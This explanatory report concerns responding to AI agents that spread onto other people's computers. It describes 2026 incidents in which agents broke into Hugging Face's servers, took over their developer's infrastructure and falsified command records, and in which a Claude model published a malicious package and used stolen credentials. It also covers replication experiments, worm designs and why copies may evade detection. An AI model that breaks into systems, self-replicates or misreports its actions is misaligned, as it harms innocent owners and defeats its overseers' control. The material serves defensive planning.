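# Responding to autonomous AI agents that spread onto other people's computers

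## What changes when an AI agent runs on someone else's computer

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act on its own, for example by running commands and using the internet. Usually a company runs the model on servers it owns or rents, and can stop the agent by stopping the model. The company has less control, and may have none, once the agent runs on computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with it. Those people may not know the agent is there. The company that built the model may have no access to their computers, and anyone who knows how to delete the agent remotely may have no right to do so.

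In a hypothetical case, an AI agent is active on 10,000 machines in several countries. Most are household devices such as routers, television boxes and old laptops. Others are small firms' office computers or servers that customers rent from a large cloud provider, and a few are in hospitals. Each machine is a host, meaning a computer on which an agent runs or acts without permission. The owner is the innocent person or organisation the host belongs to. A rented server has two owners, since the cloud provider owns the hardware and the customer owns the work and data on it.

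Ten thousand is a modest number for ordinary computer crime. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that act together, usually without their owners' knowledge), included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The mixture of owners is also realistic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure, with occasional checks by a human operator. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but the security firm that found its logs did not say whether it had checked this with the victims.

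### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that encode what it has learned. They are stored as a file. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte, and one with 9 billion fills about 18 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers of closed models keep the models' weights to themselves. Users send requests to the company's servers, so the company can watch for abuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with users who had misused its Claude models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the model or stop it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared such a model to a helper that "you just get to take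 home and do whatever you want with". People who download the model can also remove its safety training.

Open weights also help people respond to attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation because closed models had misclassified their questions as an attack and refused to help.

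### Where the model runs

Anyone trying to stop the agent on the 10,000 machines most needs to know where the model driving it runs. There are four main arrangements.

| What is on the host | Where the model runs | Who could stop the agent | Must someone touch the owner's machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foothold: access, or a small program | The developer's servers | The developer | Not to stop the agent, but to clear away what it left behind |
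| The agent's instructions and memory | A commercial provider's servers | The model provider, the host's owner, or the company hosting the machine | Not to stop the agent, unless it finds another model |
| A whole resident copy, weights included | The host itself | The owner, or anyone able to shut the host down or delete the copy | Yes |
| Part of a resident copy | Several hosts working together | The owners of enough of the hosts, or the network providers that connect them | Some of the machines, or their connections |

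A foothold is the most favourable case for the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* recounts, but their models ran on OpenAI's side. If the 10,000 machines held only footholds, the developer could halt the agent on all of them at once by stopping the model, but anything the agent had already left there would remain. A stolen password still works after the model has stopped, and an ordinary program that repeats a fixed task can keep running without a model.

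To halt the model, the developer must also control its own servers. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI's agents came back from Hugging Face and took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Large AI systems run across many machines, so even a company running its own system can't stop it by switching off one machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need.

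In the next arrangement, the agent runs on the host but sends every question to a commercial model elsewhere. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that attracted a lot of interest in early 2026, works this way. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which hold its instructions, personality and notes. The agent can copy itself by uploading those files to another server, which takes about a second, and starting the freely available framework there. Some writers on AI safety call an agent that spreads this way a personality self-replicator, because it copies the text that shapes its behaviour but not the model.

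Because the agent is so small, each copy depends on a machine to run on and a model to answer its requests, and somebody has to pay for both. A model provider that recognised the requests could cut off all 10,000 copies by refusing to answer, without accessing any of the host machines. The copies would then have to switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, and the framework allows both.

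An agent might also use a model that somebody else pays for. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the instructions of an attack tool built to exploit such services. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the tool's operators avoided both the bill and account bans by running their attacks through models that strangers had left open or through stolen access keys. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them searches for open models, attempts with stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. So the model behind an agent may run on the server or account of a second innocent party, in addition to the owner of the computer the agent is on. Even cancelling a stolen key, which is about as mild as countermeasures get, can interrupt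 the work of the customer it was stolen from.

With a resident copy, the weights are on the host and the developer cannot shut it down. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a laboratory test in which an agent copied a weight file of about 119 gigabytes to another machine and started the model there. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, said of the result in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), "They can't unplug you." That is true of the developer, but a cloud company that discovers such an agent on a rented server can switch the server off, and a household can unplug its television box. However, if there are 10,000 resident copies, each must be stopped separately by people who mostly do not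 know they are hosting one, and a few surviving copies may be enough to start the spread again.

An agent whose model runs elsewhere stops working when its host loses its network connection, but a resident copy keeps running. Quarantine, which means cutting some or all of a host's network connections while leaving its contents untouched, would stop the copy from reaching other machines and taking outside orders. The copy could still act on whatever the host holds or controls, which in a hospital might be a lot. To end the copy, either the owner has to act or someone else has to delete or disable the program over the network, which is called remote removal.

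A resident copy can also run across several machines, none of which could run the model alone. A model computes in a long series of steps, so one device can do the early steps and pass the results to the next device. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a fairly large model this way on 15 cheap Android TV boxes, though slowly. At 15 devices per copy, the 10,000 hosts would run about 670 copies. Losing one device would stop a copy unless another device held the same part of the model. Quarantine would also be far more effective than against a copy on a single machine, because the devices must exchange results for every word the model produces. However, an owner who inspected one device would find only a fragment of the model, and the rest might be in other countries.

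One agent can combine several of these arrangements. For example, a few resident copies on powerful rented servers could direct footholds on thousands of household devices. Clearing the household devices would then leave the resident copies running. Responders who guess wrong about where the model runs may waste their own effort and the owners' patience on the wrong machines.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

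Newspapers use "rogue AI" for events that call for quite different responses. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking in, which is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, from breaking out, which is getting past the barriers meant to contain the agent. Both have happened, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. An agent can also break in without breaking out, if the people running it have given it internet access. Full escape, after which an agent keeps running where its developer cannot reach it, was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026. (Sourbut's remaining type, insider infiltration, is hypothetical as well and raises other problems.)

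In the known incidents, agents that broke loose left footholds, one of the four arrangements. The harder cases come mostly from experiments, but may soon occur outside experiments too. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judged that small models that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon after the end of 2026.

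The idea of escape fits closed models better than open ones. A closed model's weights have to leave the company before a copy can run anywhere else. The weights of an open model are already public, so someone could release an agent built on it without having to get past any barrier. The fact that no model has fully escaped so far is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

Some experts object to the whole vocabulary. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in very poorly secured test environments, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face breach negligence. They may well be right about the cause, which matters for deciding who should pay. But the cause makes little difference to the owner of a host, because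 removing an agent from a hospital server, for example, takes the same work whether it got there through its developer's carelessness or by design.

In September 2026, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations defined loss of control more practically, as the point when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not specify which humans. The developer of a resident copy on a hospital's server cannot control it, but the hospital's technicians can stop it once they know about it and can do without the server.

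### Who is involved, and what they have to settle

Owners have the clearest right to act on a host but are often the least able to. A household may not know that its television box can run an AI agent. A hospital has technical staff, but may have to move work to other machines before it can switch off a host. The developer knows the model best and controls what runs on its own servers, but it has no more right than anyone else to enter a stranger's computer.

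A cloud provider can halt a rented server, and an internet provider can cut or filter a household's connection, both without opening the owner's files. Police can look for the human operator, if there is one, but an arrest does not stop copies that are already running. Courts can order companies to act or authorise officials to do so. A cyber agency, the government body responsible for defending computer systems, can gather reports from many victims and recognise that they belong to one event. Foreign states are also involved because the host computers are in several countries. Each state has authority over the machines on its own territory and may object if another government accesses them remotely.

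These powers do not work equally well against every arrangement. According to DW, the American politicians Lieu and Moran proposed in July 2026 that the US Department of Homeland Security should be able to order a company to shut down an AI model. Such an order would work against footholds and against agents that call a commercial model. It would not stop resident copies of an open-weight model, because no company could shut those copies down.

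The parties have to settle three questions about the 10,000 machines. The first is which measures would stop the agent, and for how long. The second is how those measures would harm the owners. A deletion that makes a television box restart is a nuisance, but the same deletion on a hospital server could interrupt treatment. The third is what harm would come from leaving the agent alone, including harm to people who own none of the machines.

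The last question is who decides. In the forum post *who is responsible for shutting down rogue ai*, a writer looked for the agency responsible for shutting down a rogue AI on a commercial cloud. The writer found little earlier discussion, thought the agency should ideally be international, and guessed that the best existing candidate was a cybercrime unit in the US Department of Defense.

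## How far and how fast copies could spread

If the agent on the 10,000 machines can copy itself, it may spread to more machines while the parties are still deciding who should act, and a response that would have been large enough on Monday may be too small by the weekend. Responders therefore need to estimate how long a copy takes to produce another and how many machines a copy could run on. Researchers at Palisade Research, the University of Toronto and Anthropic ran experiments in 2026 that bear on both questions.

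In all of these experiments, people directed the agents to spread. The results show what agents can do when someone wants them to replicate, but provide little evidence about whether an agent would start on its own.

### Copies on powerful servers

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a single written instruction to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered questions. Open-weight models copied their own weights. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model.

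| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures exclude attempts that a model refused to make. Some models refused often; the larger Qwen model, for example, refused 77 of 124 requests. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model because users can remove them. Success rates rose steeply from one generation of models to the next, and newer models have come out since the tests, so agents can probably do more now than the table shows.

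The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started the smaller Qwen model on a rented server in Canada and gave it one instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the American copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, without any human help. The researchers then ended the test while the last copy was still working.

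If every copy went on making another every 54 minutes, one copy would become 10,000 in about 12 hours. Real copies would fail much more often than this assumes. In the laboratory, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 9% of attempts at the second link of a chain and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. But a failed attempt matters little if the copy can try again. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and 6% of attempts work. The number of copies then grows by 6% an hour and doubles about every 12 hours. Even a very unreliable agent could spread faster than people could clear machines by hand, as long as it kept finding new targets.

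Finding suitable computers may be the main difficulty. Air and colleagues built the target servers themselves, each with one easy weakness and none of the layers of defence a company would normally have, and told the agents where they were. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search for machines that it could both break into and use. A model of this size needs a server with at least one powerful GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, and few servers reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues think this shortage is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether an agent could overcome it. The outside experts whom Live Science consulted about these tests also found the result less dramatic than it sounded.

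The shortage should also help responders because servers with powerful GPUs mostly belong to cloud companies, universities and technology firms, which have staff who can inspect them. If resident copies could fit only on these servers, the number of copies would be limited and most of the servers' owners would be able to act.

### Strong machines that serve weak ones

An agent can partly get around the GPU shortage by running its model on only a few of the machines it takes over. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that works this way. When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, send their queries to the machines that have the model, so the worm doesn't need a commercial model provider.

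The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given these machines weaknesses that are common in real companies. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

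Growth from one machine to about 20 in a week is an average of one doubling every 1.6 days. The worm probably spread faster at first, because a network of 33 machines soon runs short of targets. The pace would differ on the open internet, which has vastly more machines, but most of them don't have a deliberately planted weakness.

The experiment was in one respect easier on defenders than a real attack would be, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and no instructions to cover its tracks. A criminal who built a similar worm would have no reason to leave these out.

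Removing the worm from a camera stops only that copy, but shutting down a GPU machine also cuts off every weaker copy that relies on it, at least until those copies find a replacement. However, Guan and colleagues stress that the worm sets up many such machines as it spreads, and that removing any one of them would not halt it.

### Copies on household devices

Most of the 10,000 hosts in the hypothetical case are household devices, which are far more numerous than GPU servers but far less powerful. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might hijack the entire internet with "a persistent botnet" in a year or less. Geo News reports in *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the company ran experiments in October meant to show how such a botnet might get the computing power it needed.

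The researchers, Zhou and Freeman, tested the parts of the process separately. In one test, 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, together ran a model with 26 billion weights. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a word or part of one, so this is roughly one word every three or four seconds.

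In another test, a model with 9 billion weights had to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It managed this on eight of nine types of machine, from small developer boards to Apple computers and large servers.

Zhou and Freeman tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices that they had left unprotected. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so holding it in memory would take over 250 of the better TV boxes. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other open-weight models they tested could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

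In the test, a large model on a good server spread a small model to weak devices. Nobody has yet shown a small model spreading itself from one weak device to another. This matters to responders because shutting down the one server would have ended the spread in the test, but a small model that could spread itself would not depend on such a server.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, has similar doubts. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that breaking into the simulated devices was trivial and argues that dividing a model among several devices is "not full propagation" of the kind that worms achieve. He expects a real AI botnet to place a small program on each device and direct it from elsewhere in the network. The number of hijacked devices would then be a poor guide to the number of copies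 of the model. Bailey does think self-replicating models are coming, and mainly disputes what form they will take and how much harm they will do.

Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. He called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

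Anthropic's estimates support Martin on the television boxes. At the speed of those boxes, the model with 9 billion weights would need 28 to 51 hours to start running on a new host, and the one with 26 billion weights would need 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can do its work within seconds of arriving. Even a fleet of two million devices, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would have only as much computing power for this purpose as about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, so it could not support much AI reasoning. It could still do a lot of damage, since botnets don't need AI for that. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up of devices such as routers and cameras, made Amazon, PayPal and Twitter unreachable for many users.

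Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at the fastest speed. But the copies would share that work, so it would take far less calendar time. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, starting from one, it would pass two million in nine weeks, after 21 doublings. The slow setup makes an early response much more promising than it would be against a conventional worm, but it would not keep the numbers small for long.

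The spread might also speed up. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes a test in which copies left notes for their successors. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A responder who measured growth in the first few days and assumed it would stay constant could end up with too few people.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They base this on how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. A small model that reached the same score might still be less reliable at this task, and a higher score would not make a model run faster on weak hardware such as a television box. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget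 that the summer of 2027 would have been a more natural guess. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said of the likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ji thinks it reasonable to consider the possibility after the incidents of 2026 but warns against reading it as a forecast.

Anthropic's date and Canal's are months apart, and setting up a response across several countries could easily take longer than that. A bigger uncertainty is whether agents will spread through data centres, where the processors are fast enough to remove the delays that Martin and Tom's Hardware rely on. Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this kind of spread, as The Korea Times notes in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. The chain of servers in Air and colleagues' test comes closer, but the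 targets were built to be easy.

### Could a large number of copies stay hidden?

The fear that nobody could clear away such copies predates the experiments. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The paper describes agents that earn money, for instance through fraud, and spend it on computing power spread over many hidden clusters of machines. METR concluded that authorities would find it impractical to shut down most of the clusters. No model could carry out all the steps at the time, so METR was reasoning about future agents, and largely about ones that pay for their machines. The owner of a hijacked computer, by contrast, never agreed to host an agent and may notice that something is wrong.

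The natural reply to METR is that larger operations are easier to detect. More copies generate more network traffic and more complaints, and each copy that investigators find may lead them to others. Tom's Hardware argues that on household devices, distributing files of several gigabytes and passing results between the parts of a divided model would create enough traffic to make the activity very easy to spot.

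Air and colleagues are less confident about servers. Large model files and busy GPUs are normal at a company that works with AI, so a new copy might not stand out there. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes a copy needed with the 10 days organisations typically take to detect an intruder, a median from the security firm Mandiant. The reply to METR therefore works better for homes, where a television box sending out gigabytes of data would be unusual, than for data centres, where GPU servers normally receive that much.

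Growth also makes it more likely that someone will notice the spread, but noticing it is much easier than finding every copy. A company that discovers one infected server still has to search all its others. The copies keep multiplying in the meantime, and if their number doubles every three days, a 10-day delay means about ten times as many.

### How many copies responders must stop each day

The race between copying and removal follows a simple formula, at least while vulnerable machines are plentiful. Let *b* be the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and *d* the rate at which responders stop existing ones, both per day. If there are *N*₀ copies at the start, then after *t* days there are

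*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((*b* − *d*)*t*)

where exp stands for the exponential function, which describes growth or decline by a constant percentage in each period. If *b* is larger than *d*, the number of copies rises. If *d* is larger, it falls, and if they are equal it stays the same. Anything that prevents a copy from making more copies counts towards *d*. Quarantine counts as much as deletion here.

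When nobody removes any copies, the growth rate *b* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the doubling time. For a doubling time of three days, *b* is 0.231 per day, so 10,000 copies become about 12,600 after one day. To hold the number at 10,000, responders must stop about 2,600 of the 12,600 copies, or 21%, each day.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Share to stop each day to hold steady | Copies to stop each day, starting from 10,000 |
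|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | One attempt an hour, of which 6% succeed | 75% | 30,000 |
| 1.6 days | Average over a week in Guan and colleagues' network | 35% | 5,400 |
| 3 days | Illustration of the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect | 21% | 2,600 |
| 7 days | A slower spread, for comparison | 9% | 1,000 |

Small differences in effort around the threshold lead to opposite results. If the number of copies would double every three days unchecked, and responders stop 10% of them each day, the number still doubles every five and a half days. If responders stop 30% a day, it halves every five and a half days. Even then, they need about ten weeks to get from 10,000 copies to one, and the last copies may well be the hardest to find.

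Copies are much easier to contain when each one is spread over many devices. Suppose each copy of a model is divided among 15 television boxes, with no spares. If responders clear 1.5% of the boxes each day, about 20% of the copies lose at least one box and stop, which is nearly enough to offset growth that doubles the number of copies every three days. The advantage shrinks if a copy keeps spares or can quickly recruit a replacement, because it then loses only the boxes that responders clear.

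Responders would not know *b* in advance. They could estimate it by counting hosts on successive days, but the count will also rise as they get better at finding copies, and this can look like growth. They may have to decide how much effort to put in before they can tell actual growth from better detection.

### Why removal needs repair

Removing a copy does not fix the weakness that let it in, so another copy can enter the same way unless someone also repairs the machine, for example by installing an update or replacing a default password. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats *b* as fixed, but *b* depends on how many vulnerable machines are left.

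Suppose that 100,000 machines are vulnerable and that copies try them at random. Attempts on machines that already have a copy are wasted, so growth slows as the copies spread. Responders remove 10% of the copies a day but don't repair the vulnerability, so every machine they clean can be infected again. If the number of copies initially doubles every three days, it eventually settles where new infections balance removals. This happens when a share of 1 − *d*/*b* of the vulnerable machines is infected, where *b* is the initial rate of new infections per copy and *d* is the removal rate. In this example, the share is about 54%, or 54,000 machines. Responders would have to keep cleaning more than 5,000 machines a day indefinitely, many of them for the second or third time.

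If owners and manufacturers repair a share *r* of the vulnerable machines, that share of the attempts fails and the growth rate drops to *b*(1 − *r*). Once this is below *d*, the number of copies falls towards zero. In the example, with removal still at 10% a day, this happens when they have repaired a little over 54% of the vulnerable machines. Vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everybody for the same reason.

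Responders still need to stop running copies even if they repair vulnerable machines. If they stopped none, the copies would eventually reach every vulnerable machine that nobody had repaired. The 54% threshold also depends on copies wasting time on repaired machines. If a copy can quickly tell which machines to skip, repairs slow it down less until vulnerable machines become scarce.

AI agents make repair harder than it was with older worms. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on weaknesses that its makers had chosen in advance, so an update that fixed them kept it out. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a separate approach for each machine, so fixing one weakness would leave others open. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, because it could read the published warnings about them.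 A machine that is safe today may therefore be vulnerable again after the next warning, and the share of repaired machines can shrink unless owners keep installing updates.

Many household devices cannot be patched. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to "throw it away and buy a new one". Households would have to be persuaded to spend money replacing a device that still seems to work. Unless responders use a counter-worm, which would enter machines uninvited to repair them, they have to rely on owners and manufacturers, who may be slow to act.

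Bailey therefore recommends the familiar precautions of installing updates, using good passwords and keeping devices isolated from one another. Bailey argues that even a capable agent will struggle against well-protected devices. These measures work best before an outbreak, when each one lowers *b* without interrupting service, but they also determine whether a clean-up lasts. If responders stop all but ten of the 10,000 copies and then do nothing more, ten doublings would bring the number back to where it was, which takes a month at a three-day doubling time.

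## Finding the copies and telling the owners

An outbreak of 10,000 copies that doubles every three days grows by about 2,600 copies in a day, so responders have to find and stop about that many each day to hold it steady. They also have to identify the infected machines correctly, because quarantining or wiping the wrong machine harms its owner without affecting the agent.

### What responders have to establish

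Before acting on a machine, responders need to know whether it is affected and whether the program on it is unwanted. A program is unwanted if the owner has not allowed it, so responders may not be able to tell by inspecting the program alone. They also need to know where the model runs, because that determines who can stop it.

Finding the owner can take a while because an internet address usually leads to an internet or cloud provider, and only the provider's records identify the customer. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its agents took over a container (an isolated workspace on a rented server) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal said that the agents had not compromised its own platform. A responder who contacted Modal would still have needed to reach the customer whose container was hijacked.

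The last thing to find out is who developed the agent. Knowing this helps a lot if the developer controls the model, but much less if the agent is a resident copy of an open-weight model.

Some measures require less of this knowledge than others. An internet provider can quarantine a television box without knowing who built the agent on it. To ask a developer to stop its model, responders have to know which developer's model the agent uses. Before deleting a program from a stranger's computer, they need to be nearly certain that the owner doesn't want it there.

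### Signs of an agent and their innocent explanations

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can usually see which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. On a household connection, the gigabytes transferred for a resident copy stand out, but a foothold produces much less traffic. When OpenAI's agents controlled servers at Hugging Face, a small program there checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform for new commands every five seconds. Such regular requests are a clue, but the servers seemed to be contacting their own company's website, and the traffic did not lead directly to the computers where the models ran.

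Heavy computing load is a better sign of a resident copy than of a foothold. Running a model keeps processors busy and fills memory, so a television box that hosts one may run hot and respond slowly. But games, video editing and cryptocurrency mining have similar effects.

The most awkward innocent explanation is that the owner runs the model on purpose. Many people and companies run open-weight models on their own machines, using the same weight files and software as a resident copy would. Hugging Face reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it investigated the July attack with GLM-5.2 running on its own servers. The same model directed the spread across simulated Android devices in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. If someone had scanned the internet for GLM-5.2 that week and wiped every copy, they would have destroyed the victim's investigation.

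A lawful copy and an unlawful one may differ only in who installed them and with whose permission. Installation records can help tell them apart, as can evidence that the model is controlling other hosts. Usually someone also has to ask the owner, whose answer may be wrong. In a large company, for example, the security staff may not know about a model that a colleague set up last month.

Records held by the companies that run models are the most detailed evidence, since they can include every command an agent gave, but they are difficult to search. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed that this search had missed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records. A first pass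 picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Agents can also falsify the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had made one command appear in place of another, though only on a small scale.

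Model providers' automated checks also block legitimate work by mistake, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. No model provider has records of a resident copy of an open-weight model, so responders would have to rely on cloud and network providers and on the computers' owners.

Owners know what normally runs on their machines, and their reports can point to hosts that nobody thought to scan. But a household may notice only that its television box has become slow, and assume the cause is age.

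### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector flags 99% of affected machines and clears 99% of unaffected ones. Responders use it to scan a million machines, of which 1,000 are affected.

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Cleared | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9% of the detector's alarms are correct. It rarely errs on any one machine, but with 999 unaffected machines for each affected one, even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. If responders wiped every flagged machine, they would wipe ten unaffected machines for each copy they removed.

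In general, let *p* be the share of machines that are affected, *s* the share of affected machines that the detector flags, and *q* the share of unaffected machines that it clears. The share of alarms that are correct is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the proportion of scanned machines that are affected. If responders scan only machines that have exchanged data with a known host, and 10% of those are affected, about 92% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. It therefore makes sense to start from confirmed cases and work outwards before scanning everything.

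A second check also helps. If another, equally accurate detector examined the 10,980 flagged machines and made its errors independently of the first, it would again flag about 980 affected machines and about 100 unaffected ones. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone who lawfully runs a local model is likely to set off both detectors for the same reason. If half of the 9,990 false alarms were of this kind, about 5,000 unaffected machines would remain on the list after the second check, and only about 16% of those listed would be affected.

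The accuracy responders need depends on what they plan to do. A list that is 9% correct might be good enough for asking owners to check their machines, but it would be far too inaccurate to justify deleting anything.

The ten affected machines that the detector misses also matter, because a few surviving copies can restart the spread. If responders lower the alarm threshold to catch these ten, they will flag even more owners whose machines are unaffected.

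### Hugging Face noticed first

Three incidents in 2026 tested detection and owner notification. In each, an agent acted on other people's computers while its model ran elsewhere. None is known to have involved a resident copy spreading from host to host.

OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. They closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When they disclosed the attack on 16 July, they still didn't know which model was behind it.

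According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The clean-up may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that many of their runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. This made Hugging Face's job easier by leaving fewer agents working against it.

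On 27 June, before the attack began, OpenAI had a chance to notice a problem when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside its own network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that the test could continue. (OpenAI has since told its staff to pause such activity if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem.) On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

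Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate further. In an account that its agents had used for storage, investigators found credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the storage account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The connection became clear when the two companies compared their evidence, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that by then the threat had long been contained and the FBI knew of it.

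The owner acted first and cleared its own servers without learning who the attacker was. But it could not stop the agents, which went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI had to do that. It ended the tests and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models. On 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI had overlooked that version on its own computers for several days, so responders should expect to overlook copies on strangers' machines for much longer.

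The agents affected other owners as well. They used the Modal customer's container as a base for reaching Hugging Face, and the storage account belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI traced both through its own investigation and mentions no warning from either owner. In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. Hugging Face's quick response is a poor guide to what most owners could manage, because it is an AI company with its own security staff, good monitoring and enough GPUs to run a very large model.

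### The registry withdrew a package before its users knew

The second incident involved software that other people installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model, during a security test, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it.

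An intermediary acted first in this case, withdrawing the package after an hour, which probably kept the number of affected systems small. But withdrawing a package only prevents new installations. One of the 15 affected systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. Removing the package from PyPI did not cancel those credentials, and only someone who knew about the theft could cancel them.

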